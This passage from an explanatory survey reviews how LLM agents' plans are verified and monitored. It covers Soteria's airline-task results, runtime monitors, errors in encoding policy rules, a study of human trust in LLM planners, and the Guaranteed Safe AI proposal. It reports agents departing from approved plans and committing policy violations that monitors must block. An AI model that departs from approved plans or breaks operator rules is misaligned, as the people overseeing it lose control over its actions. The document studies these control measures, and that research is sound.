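He et al. also added Soteria's parts one at a time for the airline tasks. The sub-plans in the table are ready-made plans for standard procedures such as refunds, and the planner can combine them.

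| Version | Violations, GPT-5.4-mini | Violations, Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 13 | 27 |
| Plan verified by Dafny | 10 | 24 |
| Verified plan with sub-plans | 12 | 22 |
| The same, with the monitor | 0 | 0 |

Verifying the plans prevented few violations. When GPT-5.4-mini had sub-plans, 65 of its 68 plans passed verification, so most of the remaining violations probably came from the agent departing from its plan. A verified plan therefore gives an approver little protection unless something enforces the plan or the rules during execution.

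Soteria has a strict mode that permits only the actions in the plan. In its usual mode, the agent may depart from the plan as long as it breaks no rule. If a customer also wants to look up a second reservation, the usual mode allows this harmless step and the strict mode blocks it. An employee who approves a plan in the usual mode is therefore approving any action the rules allow.

A monitor alone can't enforce every rule in time. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) gives the example of a rule that every search must eventually be followed by a citation. The agent could still add the citation at any point before it finishes, so the monitor can't report a violation until then. Checking the plan in advance can show whether every branch includes the later step, and Soteria does this for the rule about reading files back.

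How a monitor responds to violations also matters. Elkoussy and Perez tried two responses with seven models. In one, the monitor blocked a forbidden call and issued a warning, but let the call through if the agent repeated it unchanged. This improved compliance for five of the models. In the other, the monitor ended the run after three violations of the same rule. This gave the worst results of any setting for four models, because the agents had no chance to recover.

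### Whether the rules match the policy

While reviewing their results, He and colleagues found that they had encoded some rules wrongly and left out others, although people had already checked the rules against the policy. Each set has only 24 to 41 rules and took a few hours to prepare. A company with a longer policy should expect to find such errors too.

In *interwhen*, a language model translates an English policy into a formal specification, then writes a checking program in Lean and a proof that the program agrees with the specification. An approver no longer has to trust that the program matches the specification. But the proof doesn't cover the translation from English, so if the model misreads a refund policy, the program will enforce the misreading.

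*MANTRA* (2026) describes a way to find some of these mistakes. The solver Z3 takes two formal descriptions of the same procedure, a workflow model and a list of compliance checks, and searches for a sequence of actions on which they conflict. Suppose a check requires an agent to look at the inventory before assigning a warehouse worker, but the workflow model doesn't. Z3 could then return a sequence in which the agent assigns the worker first. A warehouse manager who can't read logical formulas can still judge whether that sequence should be allowed. The method can't find a mistake that both descriptions share.

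### How people judge the plans

In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied how people respond to plans from a conventional planner, Fast Downward, and a language model, GPT-4o. They recruited 30 people online and showed them plans for a robot that carries balls between rooms. Each person saw two plans in each of four conditions and received a bonus for accepting correct plans and rejecting wrong ones. The researchers arranged for half of GPT-4o's plans to be wrong, while all of Fast Downward's were correct.

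In one condition, GPT-4o's plans came with an explanation of why they were right or wrong. In another, participants chose a line from which GPT-4o should rewrite the plan. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 before and after learning more about the plan.

| Condition | Correct decisions out of 2 | Trust before | Trust after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Downward | 1.76 | 5.68 | 6.27 |
| GPT-4o | 1.52 | 3.97 | 3.85 |
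| GPT-4o with explanations | 1.76 | Similar to GPT-4o alone | Similar to GPT-4o alone |
| GPT-4o with rewriting | 1.38 | 4.12 | 4.45 |

People clearly placed more trust in the planner with correct plans. The difference in correct decisions between Fast Downward and GPT-4o was not statistically significant, and it would be hard to interpret even if it were, because someone who accepted every plan without reading it would have scored 2 with Fast Downward and 1 with GPT-4o.

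Chen and colleagues conclude that explanations helped people judge plans, and the difference was significant. But the explanations stated whether the plan was correct, and participants read them before deciding. Participants with GPT-4o alone decided before learning the answer. The improvement may therefore come from being told the answer rather than from the reasons given for it. More surprisingly, participants who had been told the answer still decided wrongly about one time in eight.

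The researchers also wrote the explanations by hand, and explanations from a language model might be less accurate. When participants could have a plan rewritten, they trusted GPT-4o slightly more and judged its plans slightly less accurately, though neither change was statistically significant. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may have assumed a rewritten plan was a corrected one.

*VeriPlan* (2025) describes a tool for everyday planning that combines a language model with a model checker. The tool translates users' requirements into formal rules and includes a control for how flexible the rules are. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a study with 12 people found that model checking improved the quality of their plans and their satisfaction. Those participants were planning for themselves, though, and an employee who approves dozens of an agent's plans a day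 may read them less carefully, especially if the validator has accepted them all.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to base AI safety more generally on this kind of checking. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose that AI systems come with a quantitative safety guarantee, which requires three components. A world model describes how the system affects its environment, a safety specification states what the system must or must not do, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. In Soteria, the descriptions of the airline's tools serve as a small world model, the company's rules as the specification, and Dafny as the verifier.

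The main objection is that nobody can write an adequate world model for an open environment. The airline's agent has a fixed list of tools with known effects. An agent that can run any program, or persuade people to act for it, can affect the world in ways its designers never listed, and a proof covers only the effects included in the model.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the world model only has to cover the effects that matter to the specification. How much detail this takes depends on the specification and on where the system operates. A model for checking cancellations, for example, can leave out the weather. When designers are unsure of an effect, they should, if possible, make the model allow for more outcomes than can really happen. If they don't know whether a tool also emails the customer, the model can include both possibilities, and the verifier then accepts only plans that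 are safe either way.

This is a good reply for narrow specifications. It is weaker for a specification like "the system never causes serious harm", because almost any effect could matter. Assuming more effects than can actually occur doesn't solve this, because hardly any plan would then pass.

Doubt about the world model also limits how strong a guarantee can be. Suppose a verifier proves that the probability of harm is at most one in a million if the model is right, and there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong in some important way. The overall probability of harm is then at most

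0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 ≈ 1%

Almost all of this comes from the chance that the model is wrong, so a stronger proof would hardly lower it. The proposal allows several world models, each with its own probability, which accounts for some of the doubt but not for effects nobody thought of.

Soteria shows that by 2026 researchers could enforce a few dozen rules for agents with known tools, after a few hours of preparation for each domain. Soteria halts if a tool returns a result that contradicts the tool's description, so it can detect some errors in its world model while running. Such methods cannot yet handle long tasks in less restricted environments. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* found no study that applied model checking to realistic tasks such as repairing large software projects, where a plan may involve hundreds of actions and the number of states to check grows too quickly.
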